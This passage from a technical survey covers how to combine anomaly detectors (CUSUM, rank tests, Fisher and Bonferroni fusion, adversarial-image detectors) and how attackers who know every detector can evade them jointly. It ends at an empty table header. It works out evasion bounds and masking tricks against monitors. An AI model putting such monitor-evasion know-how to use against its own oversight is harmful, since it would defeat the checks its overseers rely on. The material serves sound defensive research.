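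The experimenters then drove a real ground vehicle through four goal points at 0.15 metres a second, with a restricted area marked on the floor. They falsified the readings from its heading sensor with the same two kinds of attack. The magnitude test detected neither attack. The Wilcoxon test's alarm rate rose during the first attack, and the runs test's alarm rate rose during the second. The vehicle still entered the restricted area both times, so a monitor like this also needs a response that takes over when the alarm rate rises.

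### What a magnitude test remembers

A magnitude test can also become harder to evade if it remembers earlier residuals. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared one with memory and one without. Both start from the same score. If a system has m sensors, r is the list of their residuals and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal noise, the score is

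z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

This is the squared size of the residuals in units of noise, and it averages m in normal operation. The chi-squared detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. It remembers nothing, so an attacker can keep z at α indefinitely. The CUSUM detector keeps a running total,

S = max(0, previous S + z − b),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold. It then resets S to zero. The constant b has to be larger than m, or the total would keep growing in normal operation. S remembers how far the scores have exceeded b since the total was last zero.

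Murguia and Ruths considered attacks that never raise an alarm, by an attacker who knows everything about the system and can falsify every sensor. Against CUSUM, such an attacker can make one large jump that brings S up to its threshold, but after that a constant attack can't keep z above b. The effect of the jump fades if the system's dynamics are stable. Since z is a squared size, the lasting deviations that the two detectors permit have the ratio

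√(α/b).

For two sensors and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, α lies between 9.21 and 4.61, and b can be close to 2. The chi-squared detector then permits a deviation 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as CUSUM does. The two permit the same deviation only if the chi-squared detector has a false-alarm rate of 37%. (The paper gives "at least two times" and 63%, but the first figure leaves out the square root and the second is the share of normal readings that raise no alarm.)

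In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 2%, Murguia and Ruths set b to 6, twice its minimum, and the ratio was only 1.28. With b close to 3, the ratio would have been about 1.8. A low b limits the attacker more, but it also makes the total sensitive to small errors in the noise model.

A second advantage of CUSUM's memory is that the attacker has to know the current value of S to make the initial jump without raising an alarm. The system doesn't send S over the network, so the attacker would have to reconstruct it from every reading since the detector started. Murguia and Ruths assume the attacker knows S anyway, to find the worst case.

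*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a detector with a fixed-length memory, which adds up the last few values of z and compares the sum with a threshold. The next table uses the paper's settings for three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column follows from the square-root rule above.

| Detector | Threshold on the sum | Largest constant z without an alarm | Permitted deviation (CUSUM = 1) |
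|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one step | 7.81 | 7.81 | 1.61 |
| Chi-squared, last 4 steps | 21.03 | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Chi-squared, last 50 steps | 179.58 | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM with b = 3 | – | 3.00 | 1 |

A longer window averages out more of the noise, so the threshold per step can move closer to the normal average of 3. A plain sum over a long window therefore gives most of the benefit of CUSUM. The damage an attack does depends on its direction as well as its size. In the simulation, the most damaging mix of changes to the three sensors did 163% more damage than changing all three equally.

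CUSUM and the Wilcoxon test both catch small, lasting attacks, but CUSUM uses the size of the residuals and discards their signs. If the residuals of a single sensor all equal 0.9σ, then z is 0.81, below its normal average of 1, and the CUSUM total never grows. The Wilcoxon test still fires because every residual is positive.

The two therefore work better together. In a calculation for one sensor, an attacker who must avoid all alarms can keep the average residual as high as 1.96σ against the magnitude test alone and about 1σ against CUSUM alone. Against the magnitude and Wilcoxon tests together, with a window of 100, the limit is 0.73σ. Adding CUSUM forces the attacker to reduce the 37 large residuals to about 1.64σ each, which lowers the average to 0.61σ. Each test has its own false-alarm rate of 5%, so the combination raises more false alarms than any single test. The next section covers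 how to set a common rate.

### Too few alarms

An attack that sets off no alarms can still be detected, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate goes 100 independent readings without an alarm only about 0.6% of the time. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems from Serial Magnitude and Sign* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) therefore distinguishes zero-alarm attacks from hidden attacks, which set off alarms at the normal rate. Its detector measures how often the change in z from one step to the next is unusually large and how often that change switches sign, and it looks for rates outside the normal range. An attacker who holds z constant fails this check because the large changes disappear.

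The worst-case calculation for the three-test monitor covers only attacks that never exceed the magnitude threshold, so it leaves out hidden attacks. If the operator ignores single alarms and reacts only to a raised alarm rate, an attacker can introduce enormous errors as long as the alarm rate stays at its normal 5%. For example, one residual of 20σ in every 20 adds 1σ to the average. This hardly affects the randomness tests, because a rank doesn't depend on how far the largest residual is from the next. Tunga and colleagues report that hidden attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the defender adds another detection method. The simplest remedy is to add a second, much higher threshold and respond to any single residual that exceeds it.

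An alarm rate can also replace the window of stored residuals that the Wilcoxon and runs tests need. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) proposed CUSIGN, a detector that keeps only a few running numbers. One counter goes up by 1 when z is above its normal median and down by 1 when z is below it, but never below zero. When the counter reaches a set value τ, CUSIGN raises an alarm and resets the counter. A second counter does the same in the opposite direction. In normal operation, each counter raises an alarm on 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of steps, which is one in six for τ = 2. CUSIGN estimates the current alarm rate with a running average and treats the sensor as compromised when the rate is too high or too low. With τ = 2 and an average over roughly 100 steps, the normal range was 9.9% to 23.5%.

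In simulations on a ground vehicle, CUSIGN detected both a constant attack and an alternating one that left CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. Both attacks replaced the sensor's natural noise with a small fixed amount, which would put z below its median too often. CUSIGN probably detected this rather than the alternation, since z is a squared size and has the same value for +a and −a. CUSIGN ignores how far z is from the median, so an attacker can enlarge the values above it without affecting the counters. For this reason Bonczek and Bezzo pair it with CUSUM. *Detection and Inference of Randomness-based Behavior for Resilient Multi-vehicle Coordinated Operations* (2021) extends the method to groups of vehicles, where each checks the information it receives from its neighbours.

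### Checking the whole distribution

The worst-case attack on the three-test monitor leaves some residuals at the threshold and the rest near zero. A test of the whole distribution would catch this unusual pattern. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, used such a test in a simulated 14-bus power grid. Their main detector was a relative of CUSUM that accumulates evidence for attacks above a minimum size. It can miss attacks smaller than that minimum. It can also miss an attacker who strikes for one step and pauses for three, because the accumulated total falls during the pauses.

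Kurt and colleagues added one test for each gap and raised an alarm when any of the three tests fired. For intermittent attacks they used a Shewhart test, which fires on strong evidence from a single step. For small attacks they used Pearson's chi-squared test, which differs from the chi-squared detector above. It divides the normal range of z into five equally likely intervals and counts how many of the last 80 values fall into each. The expected count in each interval is 16. If the actual counts are N₁ to N₅, the score is the sum of (Nᵢ − 16)²/16, and the test fires when the score exceeds 25.

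At the same false-alarm rate, the combination detected small attacks after 39.5 steps on average, compared with 48.0 for the main detector alone. It was slightly slower on somewhat larger attacks, because the added tests cause some false alarms and the main detector needs a higher threshold to compensate.

Pearson's test would easily catch the worst-case attack on the three-test monitor. If 50 of the last 80 residuals are near zero and 30 are at the magnitude threshold, the score is 132.5. But an attacker who knows about it can match the usual distribution of residual sizes and choose only the signs. In a window of 100, they can make the 63 smallest residuals negative and the 37 largest positive, which still satisfies the Wilcoxon test, and arrange them in an order with a typical number of runs. The average residual is then about 0.27σ, compared with 1.96σ when the attacker faces only the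 magnitude test.

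## How should several test results be turned into one alarm?

If the three-test monitor from the previous section raises an alarm whenever any of its tests fires, its false-alarm rate is higher than that of a single test. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so if the tests are independent, the monitor's rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For m independent tests, each with a rate of α, it is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* that this makes an any-alarm rule unreliable when there are many tests. A fusion rule, which combines the test results into one alarm, has to keep the total false-alarm rate at a chosen level. Fusion rules differ in what they assume about dependence between the tests and in which attacks they miss.

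### Counting alarms

The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of m tests at a false-alarm rate of α/m. The chance that at least one test fires is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total false-alarm rate stays at or below α however the tests depend on one another. For a total of 5%, each test in the three-test monitor must run at 1.67%. This raises the magnitude threshold from 1.96σ to 2.39σ, so an attacker can cause larger deviations without triggering that test. Equivalently, the combined p-value is m times the smallest one.

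An all-alarm rule fires only when every test does. Two independent tests can then each have a 10% false-alarm rate and together have a rate of 1%. But an attacker needs to evade only one test, so the rule loses the benefit of combining detectors that miss different attacks. It misses every attack that at least one test misses, while an any-alarm rule misses only those that all the tests miss.

A majority rule lies in between. If three independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of α, the chance that at least two fire falsely is 3α² − 2α³, so each can run at 5.9% for a combined rate of 1%. If the tests are dependent, the combined rate can be as high as 1.5α, or 8.8%. The rule tolerates one faulty detector, but it misses any attack that only one detector catches, and there may be many of these even if no attack escapes all three.

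All-alarm is the right rule when an input counts as normal if it fits any one of several patterns. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) applies it to image classifiers. The method computes a p-value for each class the classifier knows and raises an alarm only if the largest is below α. A normal image belongs to one of the classes and has a valid p-value for that class, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below α. Testing only the predicted class is quicker, but the prediction may be wrong. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the bound on the false-alarm rate at α = 5% rises to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 9.75%.

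### Getting valid p-values from any score

Most detectors produce a score with no known distribution. Conformal calibration turns such a score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of normal inputs that the defender kept out of training. If n is the number of these held-out inputs and larger scores are more suspicious, then

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

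If only four of 999 held-out inputs score as high as a new input or higher, the new input's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The added 1s count the new input itself, which also keeps the p-value above zero. If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%, whatever the detector computes.

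The guarantee requires the held-out inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An ageing sensor breaks this assumption, and so does training the detector on the held-out inputs. The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across sets. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector may still miss attacks.

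Calibration also works when the tests depend on each other. A defender can combine the scores by any fixed formula and calibrate the combined score on held-out normal inputs. Haroush and colleagues do this for tests on a neural network, which processes an image in a series of layers, each made up of many channels. They compute p-values for the channels and layers from training data, and calibrate only the final score on held-out data. The false-alarm guarantee holds even though the layers are strongly dependent.

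### Combining the p-values themselves

Counting alarms ignores how close the silent tests came to firing. Fisher's method uses this information by adding up the logarithms of the p-values:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ).

If the tests are independent and the data are normal, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two tests, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q), where q is the product of the two p-values. Two p-values of 0.03 give a combined value of 0.007, which is below a 1% threshold even though neither p-value is. Fisher's method can therefore detect some manipulations that every test misses on its own.

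Other rules give more weight to the smallest p-value. Simes' method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by m/i, and takes the smallest result. The harmonic mean is m/(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₘ). The Cauchy combination converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results to get T, and converts T back to a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. The table applies the rules to three pairs of p-values.

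| Rule | 0.004 and 0.9 | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.004 and 0.996 | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm with Bonferroni | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.008 | None |
| Simes | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.008 | Independent or positively dependent |
| Harmonic mean | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.008 | Approximate, tolerates positive dependence |
| Cauchy | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.50 | Approximate for dependent tests, best at small p-values |
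| Fisher | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.026 | Independent |
| All-alarm | 0.81 | 0.004 | 0.99 | Independent |

The p-values in the first two pairs have the same product, 0.0036, so Fisher's method gives both pairs the same combined p-value. Compared with Bonferroni, it gives more weight to evidence spread over both tests and less to a single very low p-value. At a 1% threshold, Bonferroni raises an alarm on the first pair but Fisher's method does not, because the second test's high p-value weakens the combined evidence.

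An adaptive attacker can exploit Fisher's method by keeping some test scores unusually low. Suppose each score follows a standard bell curve in normal operation, and large scores are suspicious. With ten tests and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, Fisher's method raises an alarm only if the product of the p-values is below 7 × 10⁻⁹. An attacker who holds nine p-values close to 1 can therefore push the tenth score to about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean without raising an alarm, compared with 3.1 under Bonferroni.

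The Cauchy combination is even more vulnerable to calm tests masking an alarming one, as the third pair shows. Its formula turns a p-value near 1 into a large negative number, so 0.996 completely cancels 0.004. The harmonic mean, Simes and Bonferroni are hardly affected by calm tests. A defender who wants Fisher's sensitivity to evidence spread across tests can run it alongside Bonferroni, each at half the total false-alarm rate. With ten tests, a single score can then reach at most 3.3 standard deviations without raising an alarm.

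Dependence between tests matters most for Fisher's method, which counts the same evidence twice if two tests are copies of each other. A nominal false alarm rate of 1% then becomes 3.6%, and with ten copies it becomes 15%. Bonferroni gives fewer false alarms than the nominal rate when tests are copies, only 0.1% with ten of them. The harmonic mean is exact for copies but slightly too small for independent tests. With two independent tests, a threshold of 1% gives 1.03% false alarms and a threshold of 5% gives 5.5%. Calibrating the combined score on normal data corrects all these rates, but an unremarkable result from one test can still cancel a strong result from another.

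### What each added test costs

A new test can catch attacks that the others miss, but it also uses up part of the allowance for false alarms. Suppose an attack shifts one test's score by three standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows how often each rule detects this attack if the tests are independent and the total false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Number of tests | Bonferroni | Fisher |
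|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 66% | 62% |
| 10 | 46% | 25% |

Bonferroni loses detections because it raises each test's threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Fisher's method loses more because the random variation of nine uninformative tests obscures the result of the informative one. Haroush and colleagues describe the general trade-off, which is that more tests cover more kinds of anomaly, but each test that fails to detect an anomaly makes the combination less sensitive to it.

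The ranking reverses when an attack disturbs several tests. If an attack shifts each of two scores by two standard deviations, Fisher's method detects it about 66% of the time and Bonferroni about 48%. A defender should therefore choose the rule according to how many tests a typical attack would disturb, which is often just one when the detectors are complementary.

The number of held-out inputs limits how small a conformal p-value can be. With 999 inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001, so a test contributes at least 0.001 to Fisher's product however extreme its score. If an attack sends one of ten tests to that minimum while the other nine behave normally, Fisher's method with its chi-squared threshold would detect it about 16% of the time at a 1% total false-alarm rate. Bonferroni would detect it every time, but only because the minimum p-value exactly equals its threshold of 0.001. Bonferroni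 therefore needs at least 999 held-out inputs for ten tests at that false-alarm rate.

### Experiments on neural networks

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups tested these rules on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Most of the experiments concern out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs of a kind that the training data didn't contain. Nobody designed these inputs to evade the detector.

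Li and colleagues compared fusion rules on two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. At each layer, they scored how far the image was from similar training images, and the fusion rule combined the layers' p-values. The table gives the share of foreign images that each rule missed at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, averaged over five collections. The rule they call Benjamini–Hochberg is Simes' method when applied to one input.

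| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.1% | 67.8% |
| Simes | 10.7% | 45.6% |
| Cauchy | 9.5% | 41.6% |
| Fisher | 7.5% | 34.8% |

Every rule did much better than the last layer alone, and Fisher's method did best, as one would expect if a foreign image disturbs many layers a little. But with a different network and score, Fisher's method reduced the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 only from 32.0% to 29.1%. For one of the five collections, photographs of house numbers, it raised the miss rate from 34.1% to 40.0%, and Simes' method raised it to 45.6%, probably because the extra layers added more noise than evidence.

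In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) also combined p-values across layers, but tested the method on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause a wrong classification. At each layer they found the normal images most similar to the new one, counted how many belonged to each class, and measured how unusual the counts were for the predicted class. They set the alarm threshold from normal images rather than the chi-squared distribution, so dependence between layers didn't distort the false-alarm rate.

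They tried two attack methods on each of two datasets and measured average precision, which summarizes how well a detector ranks altered images above normal ones (1 is perfect). Fisher's method beat the harmonic mean in all four cases, by 0.004 to 0.020. Using every layer instead of only the last raised average precision from 0.63 to 0.74 in one case and made no difference in another. Adding a test for every pair of layers (15 more tests on one network and 28 on the other) slightly lowered average precision in all four cases. These attacks targeted only the classifier. The next section covers attackers who also target the detector.

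The tests in these experiments apply the same calculation to different layers. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, chose two tests because they fail on different inputs. Both use a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is. The typicality test treats new data as suspicious if their probability is unusually low or unusually high compared with normal data. The score test measures how strongly the new data would pull the model's parameters away from their current values.

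The score test can miss an anomaly that the typicality test catches. Suppose normal data consist of D independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's only parameters are the D means. A data point made up entirely of zeros has a score statistic of zero, so the score test doesn't flag it. But when D is large, the point has a far higher probability density than normal data typically do, so the typicality test flags it.

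Suppose instead that an attacker supplies two data points and makes every number positive without changing its size. The typicality test depends only on the sizes, so it misses this. The score test uses the squared length of the two points' sum, which is about 2D for normal data but 3.3D here, because there are no negative numbers to cancel the positive ones. Both tests miss a single such point, because changing the signs of its numbers doesn't change its length.

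Bergamin and colleagues combined the tests by Fisher's method and measured the chance that a foreign image is rated more suspicious than a normal one. They trained five models on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the foreign images. For one model, the typicality test reached 0.83, the score test 0.88 and the combination 0.94. For another, the typicality test reached only 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and lowered the combination to 0.86, below the score test's 0.91. The combination beat the better single test for three of the five models, and again for three of five when they trained the models on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the foreign images.

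They also checked the independence assumption by plotting Fisher's X for normal images from one of their models. The values followed the chi-squared distribution, as they should if the tests are independent. Any defender with enough normal data can repeat this check.

Haroush and colleagues combined test results using Simes' method across the channels of a layer, where a few channels may carry all the evidence, and Fisher's method across layers, where the evidence is more likely to be spread out. Detectors that used several layers were on average 50% more accurate than single-layer versions. To allow comparison with earlier work, they did all calibration for the main results on training data, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply to those results. They report that calibrating on held-out data made no meaningful difference to detection.

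### Learned and minimax weights

A defender who has examples of attacks can learn how much weight to give each test, usually with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an attack from the test scores. Raghuram and colleagues show that thresholding this probability is the same as thresholding a weighted sum of the scores. Weights learned from one set of attacks may not suit others. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, one detector with learned weights was among the best when they trained it on one attack method and tested it on another, but it performed poorly when they swapped the two methods.

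Minimax weighting tries to avoid betting on one kind of attack. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, assume a set of detectors, each perhaps trained on a different attack, that all output a probability that the input is an attack. Write qₖ for detector k's two probabilities, attack and normal. The defender wants one pair of probabilities q that does well whichever detector turns out to be right:

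minimise over q the largest, over k, of E[−log q], with the expectation taken under qₖ.

The quantity −log q is the usual penalty for a probability forecast, and is large when q gives a low probability to what happens. The expected penalty splits into two parts, H(qₖ) + D(qₖ‖q). The entropy H(qₖ) is the penalty that would remain even if q equalled qₖ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(qₖ‖q) is the extra penalty for using q instead. The largest sum is at most the largest entropy plus the largest divergence, and the entropy doesn't depend on q. Granese and colleagues therefore minimise this upper bound, which leaves

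minimise over q the largest, over k, of D(qₖ‖q).

The next step replaces the largest divergence with the largest weighted average, Σ ωₖ D(qₖ‖q), where the weights ωₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The value stays the same, because the largest average puts all its weight on the largest terms. The average is linear in the weights and convex in q, so the minimax theorem allows the defender to choose q after the weights and still get the same value. For fixed weights, let q̄ = Σ ωₖqₖ be the weighted mixture of the detectors. Then

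Σ ωₖ D(qₖ‖q) = Σ ωₖ D(qₖ‖q̄) + D(q̄‖q).

The last term is zero only if q = q̄, so the mixture is the best answer for any weights. The remainder is the mutual information between the choice of detector and the predicted outcome, which measures how much the detectors disagree. The solution uses the weights that maximise this mutual information. The system computes these weights separately for each input and raises an alarm when the mixture's probability of an attack exceeds a threshold.

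Because there are only two outcomes, the result depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities of an attack that any detector gives. Call them a and b. The largest divergence from q always belongs to one of these two, and the solution makes their divergences equal. This gives

ln(q\*/(1 − q\*)) = (H(a) − H(b))/(b − a),

where q\* is the combined probability of an attack and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

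If one detector gives 0.9 and three others give 0.01, the combined probability is 0.43, while a plain average would be 0.23. Three low values therefore count no more than one. They still affect the result, which would rise to 0.72 if all three were 0.5. But they can't fully cancel a high value, since the result would be 0.41 even if all three were 0.

The derivation doesn't set a false-alarm rate, so the threshold still needs calibration on normal data. It also covers the worst case only among the detectors the defender already has. The combined probability always lies between a and b, so unlike Fisher's method, the mixture can't combine several pieces of weak evidence into strong evidence.

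## What happens when the attacker knows all the detectors?

An attacker who knows every detector can try to evade them all at once by searching for a single manipulation that does harm while keeping every score below its threshold. Detectors that caught nearly every attack in their first tests have often failed once someone searched this way. The best-documented cases involve detectors for images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

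### The attacker's problem

Write h(m) for the harm that manipulation m does, c(m) for the size of the change it makes, and C for the attacker's budget. As before, sᵢ(m) is the score from detector i and tᵢ is its threshold. A white-box attacker wants to

maximise h(m), subject to s₁(m) ≤ t₁, …, sₖ(m) ≤ tₖ and c(m) ≤ C.

If the largest achievable harm reaches the level that counts as harmful, a joint evasion exists. Otherwise, the blind spots are disjoint for this attacker.

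Under an any-alarm rule, the k conditions on the scores are equivalent to requiring that the largest difference sᵢ(m) − tᵢ be at most zero. An attacker who knows all the detectors can therefore treat them as one detector with a more complicated score. An extra detector may rule out some manipulations, but it doesn't force the attacker to find a new method.

A tester learns little about how detectors withstand a joint attack by attacking each one separately and checking whether the others catch the result. Suppose the attacker controls two numbers, x and y, which can each go from 0 to 10, and the harm is x + y. One detector raises an alarm when x exceeds 9, and the other when y exceeds 9. The most harmful attack that evades the first detector is x = 9 and y = 10, which sets off the second. The most harmful attack that evades the second is x = 10 and y = 9, which sets off the first. The detectors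 therefore look perfectly complementary, but x = 9 and y = 9 evades both and does 18 units of harm, only one less than each separate attack.

With both thresholds lowered to 1, the separate attacks do 11 units of harm and each still sets off the other detector, but the best joint attack does only 2 units. If an attack must do at least 10 units to count as harmful, the blind spots overlap at the high thresholds but not at the low ones, even though the separate attacks gave the same test result both times. A harmful attack built against one detector transfers if it also evades another. Transfer proves that the two detectors share a blind spot, but if the attack doesn't transfer, they may still share one.

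For most real detectors, nobody can compute exactly the largest harm an attacker can cause undetected. Attackers and testers instead start from some input and improve it step by step. A successful search shows that the detectors can be evaded, since anyone can check the manipulation it found, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. It may have started from a bad input, or put too much weight on avoiding detection and too little on causing harm. Some scores also stay flat under small changes and then jump, so small steps don't show which changes would help.

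A test of this kind can end in three ways:

- The testers find a joint evasion that costs the attacker little more than an attack on an undefended system. The detectors then share a large blind spot.
- They find a joint evasion, but it needs a larger change or control over more data. The detectors have made the attack costlier without preventing it. The cheapest evasion found is only an upper limit on the true cost, since a better search might find a cheaper one.
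- They find no evasion. This shows only that their searches failed, unless they also have a proof or have checked every possibility.

### Do several weak detectors make a strong one?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detection methods with attacks that took each method into account. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They used two combinations whose designers had chosen the parts to work well together, and one they assembled themselves from three unrelated detectors. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and the defences.

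Feature squeezing, one of the purpose-built combinations, runs the classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colours and one smoothed by a filter. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector raises an alarm if the classifier's answers for the three versions differ too much. Its designers reported an accuracy of 99.74% on a test set in which half the pictures were altered, but the attacks in that test were not designed to evade the detector.

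The other purpose-built combination consists of a general classifier and a set of specialist classifiers that each choose among only some of the possible answers. For each digit from 0 to 9, for example, one specialist covers the digits that a simple attack most often turns that digit into, and another covers the rest. The system treats a picture as suspicious when the classifiers disagree. Its designers assumed that no alteration could fool the general classifier and all the specialists at once.

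He and colleagues sampled 100 test pictures from each collection, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for small alterations that would make the classifier err without setting off a detector. They measured each alteration's distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The search succeeded on every picture against both purpose-built combinations. The table gives the average distortion for each defence.

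| Defence | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three unrelated detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On the digits, feature squeezing forced the attacker to distort images more. Most of the increase came from reducing the colours, and fooling the full combination took only 23% more distortion than fooling that step alone. The final distortion, 4.76, is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of the range from black to white. He and colleagues call this "still very small", but a person would probably notice it.

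On the photographs, the combination seems to have been easier to evade than colour reduction alone, which is odd. An altered picture passes the combination only if the classifier gives nearly the same wrong answer for all three versions, so it should normally fool the classifier on the version with fewer colours too. So 0.95 can't be the true minimum for colour reduction, and the search must have missed smaller alterations. All the figures in the table are upper limits on the smallest alteration needed.

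The specialists raised the distortion by 81%, but part of that increase may come from a difference between the attacks. The attack on the specialists had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the attack on the undefended classifier apparently could produce any wrong digit. The specialists were also weakest when the attacker aimed at a commonly confused digit, the case their designers had concentrated on. The average distortion for those 33 pictures was only 1.86.

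The three unrelated detectors miss many of the same altered images. The joint attack needed about 60% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier, but its distortion of 0.18 is equivalent to changing each colour value by less than one brightness level out of 255.

He et al. suggest that the combination failed because attacks that fool one of its detectors can also fool the others. To check this, they built attacks against each detector separately and tested them on the other two. Two of the detectors were trained to tell normal pictures from altered ones, one from the pictures themselves and the other from the classifier's inner layers. The third, a density detector, measures how unusual a picture looks in the classifier's last hidden layer. The table shows how often each attack passed each detector.

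| Attack built against | Passes picture detector | Passes inner-layer detector | Passes density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector missed more than nine in ten attacks that weren't aimed at it, so it adds little to the other two. But attacks built against the density detector passed each of the others only about a fifth of the time. If passing one were independent of passing the other, only about 4% of these attacks would pass all three detectors. An attack built against all three at once needed little extra distortion, but a tester who tried only attacks on the density detector would have thought the combination strong.

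Transfer therefore helps the attacker but isn't necessary, as the two safety monitors in the first section also showed. In *VectorSmuggle*, by contrast, an attack built against one embedding detector also defeated another, so the tester didn't need a joint search to find their shared blind spot.

### Why good first results did not last

The simplest reason is that the first tests used attackers who ignored the detector. A second reason is that the searches for attacks were weak. He et al. warn that a quick attack may fail where a slower search that takes many small steps succeeds.

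The choice of search made a large difference when He and colleagues attacked colour reduction on the handwritten digits. Rounding the colours makes an attack harder to search for, because a tiny change to a pixel usually rounds to the same value and leaves the classifier's output unchanged. They tried two searches designed to get around this, and both succeeded on at least 99% of the pictures at every setting. With pictures reduced to pure black and white, one search needed an average distortion of 3.86 and the other needed 7.49. With eight shades of grey, the figures were 1.43 and 5.72. A tester who had used only the second search would have overestimated the distortion needed to evade the defence by a factor of two to four.

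Later defenders tried adaptive attacks, but often weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues recommended designing a new attack for each defence instead of reusing a standard one.

An attacker must fool the classifier and avoid triggering the detector at the same time. A simple search adds these two goals together, so it may keep improving one long after it has been met while making the other worse. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski et al., 2021) presents a search in which progress towards one goal interferes less with the other.

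*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports how four earlier detectors do against this search. The attacks start from pictures that the classifier gets right, and an attack counts as stopped if the classifier still gets the altered picture right or the detector raises an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the four detectors stopped 0%, 1.2%, 6.9% and 62.6% of attacks when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 1% of its range. When the limit was about 3%, none of the detectors stopped any attacks, so even the best one had made evasion only slightly harder.

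### Two scores from one network

Yun and colleagues built a newer detector from two scores that both use the classifier's own layers. The first, recovery testing, relies on small networks that learned from normal pictures to reconstruct each intermediate layer from the last one. The score is high if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second, logit-layer testing, alters the picture slightly in ways that hardly affect the classification of normal pictures. This score is high if the classifier's output changes a lot compared with its inner layers. (Logits are the raw numbers that a classifier turns into probabilities.)

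The detector uses normal pictures to convert both scores to the scale of a standard bell curve, then adds their squares. Against five standard attacks not designed to evade the detector, the combined score ranked an altered picture as more suspicious than a normal one at least 95.9% of the time. The two scores had different weak points. Recovery testing's lowest result was 85.4%, on an attack that searches at random, where logit-layer testing reached 97.5%.

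The detector did much worse against attackers who knew it. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the search by Bryniarski and colleagues failed on 33.7% of pictures. A search that directly minimised the combined score failed on only 20.7%, so testing with just the first search would have overestimated the detector again.

The second search may not be the best possible either. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for avoiding detection relative to fooling the classifier. The attacker's failure rate fell from 23.4% to 22.6% to 20.7% as the weight rose, so a still larger weight might have worked better. Results at the largest weight also varied by about 8 percentage points between runs, so an attacker could do better by repeating the search and keeping the best result.

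The next table compares each score alone with the combination, to show whether each score still catches attacks the other misses when the attacker knows both. In every case, the attacker targets every score the system uses. The table gives the share of pictures on which the attacker failed, at a false-alarm rate of 50%, which is far higher than most operators would accept.

| Score in use | Search by Bryniarski and colleagues | Direct search |
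|---|---|---|
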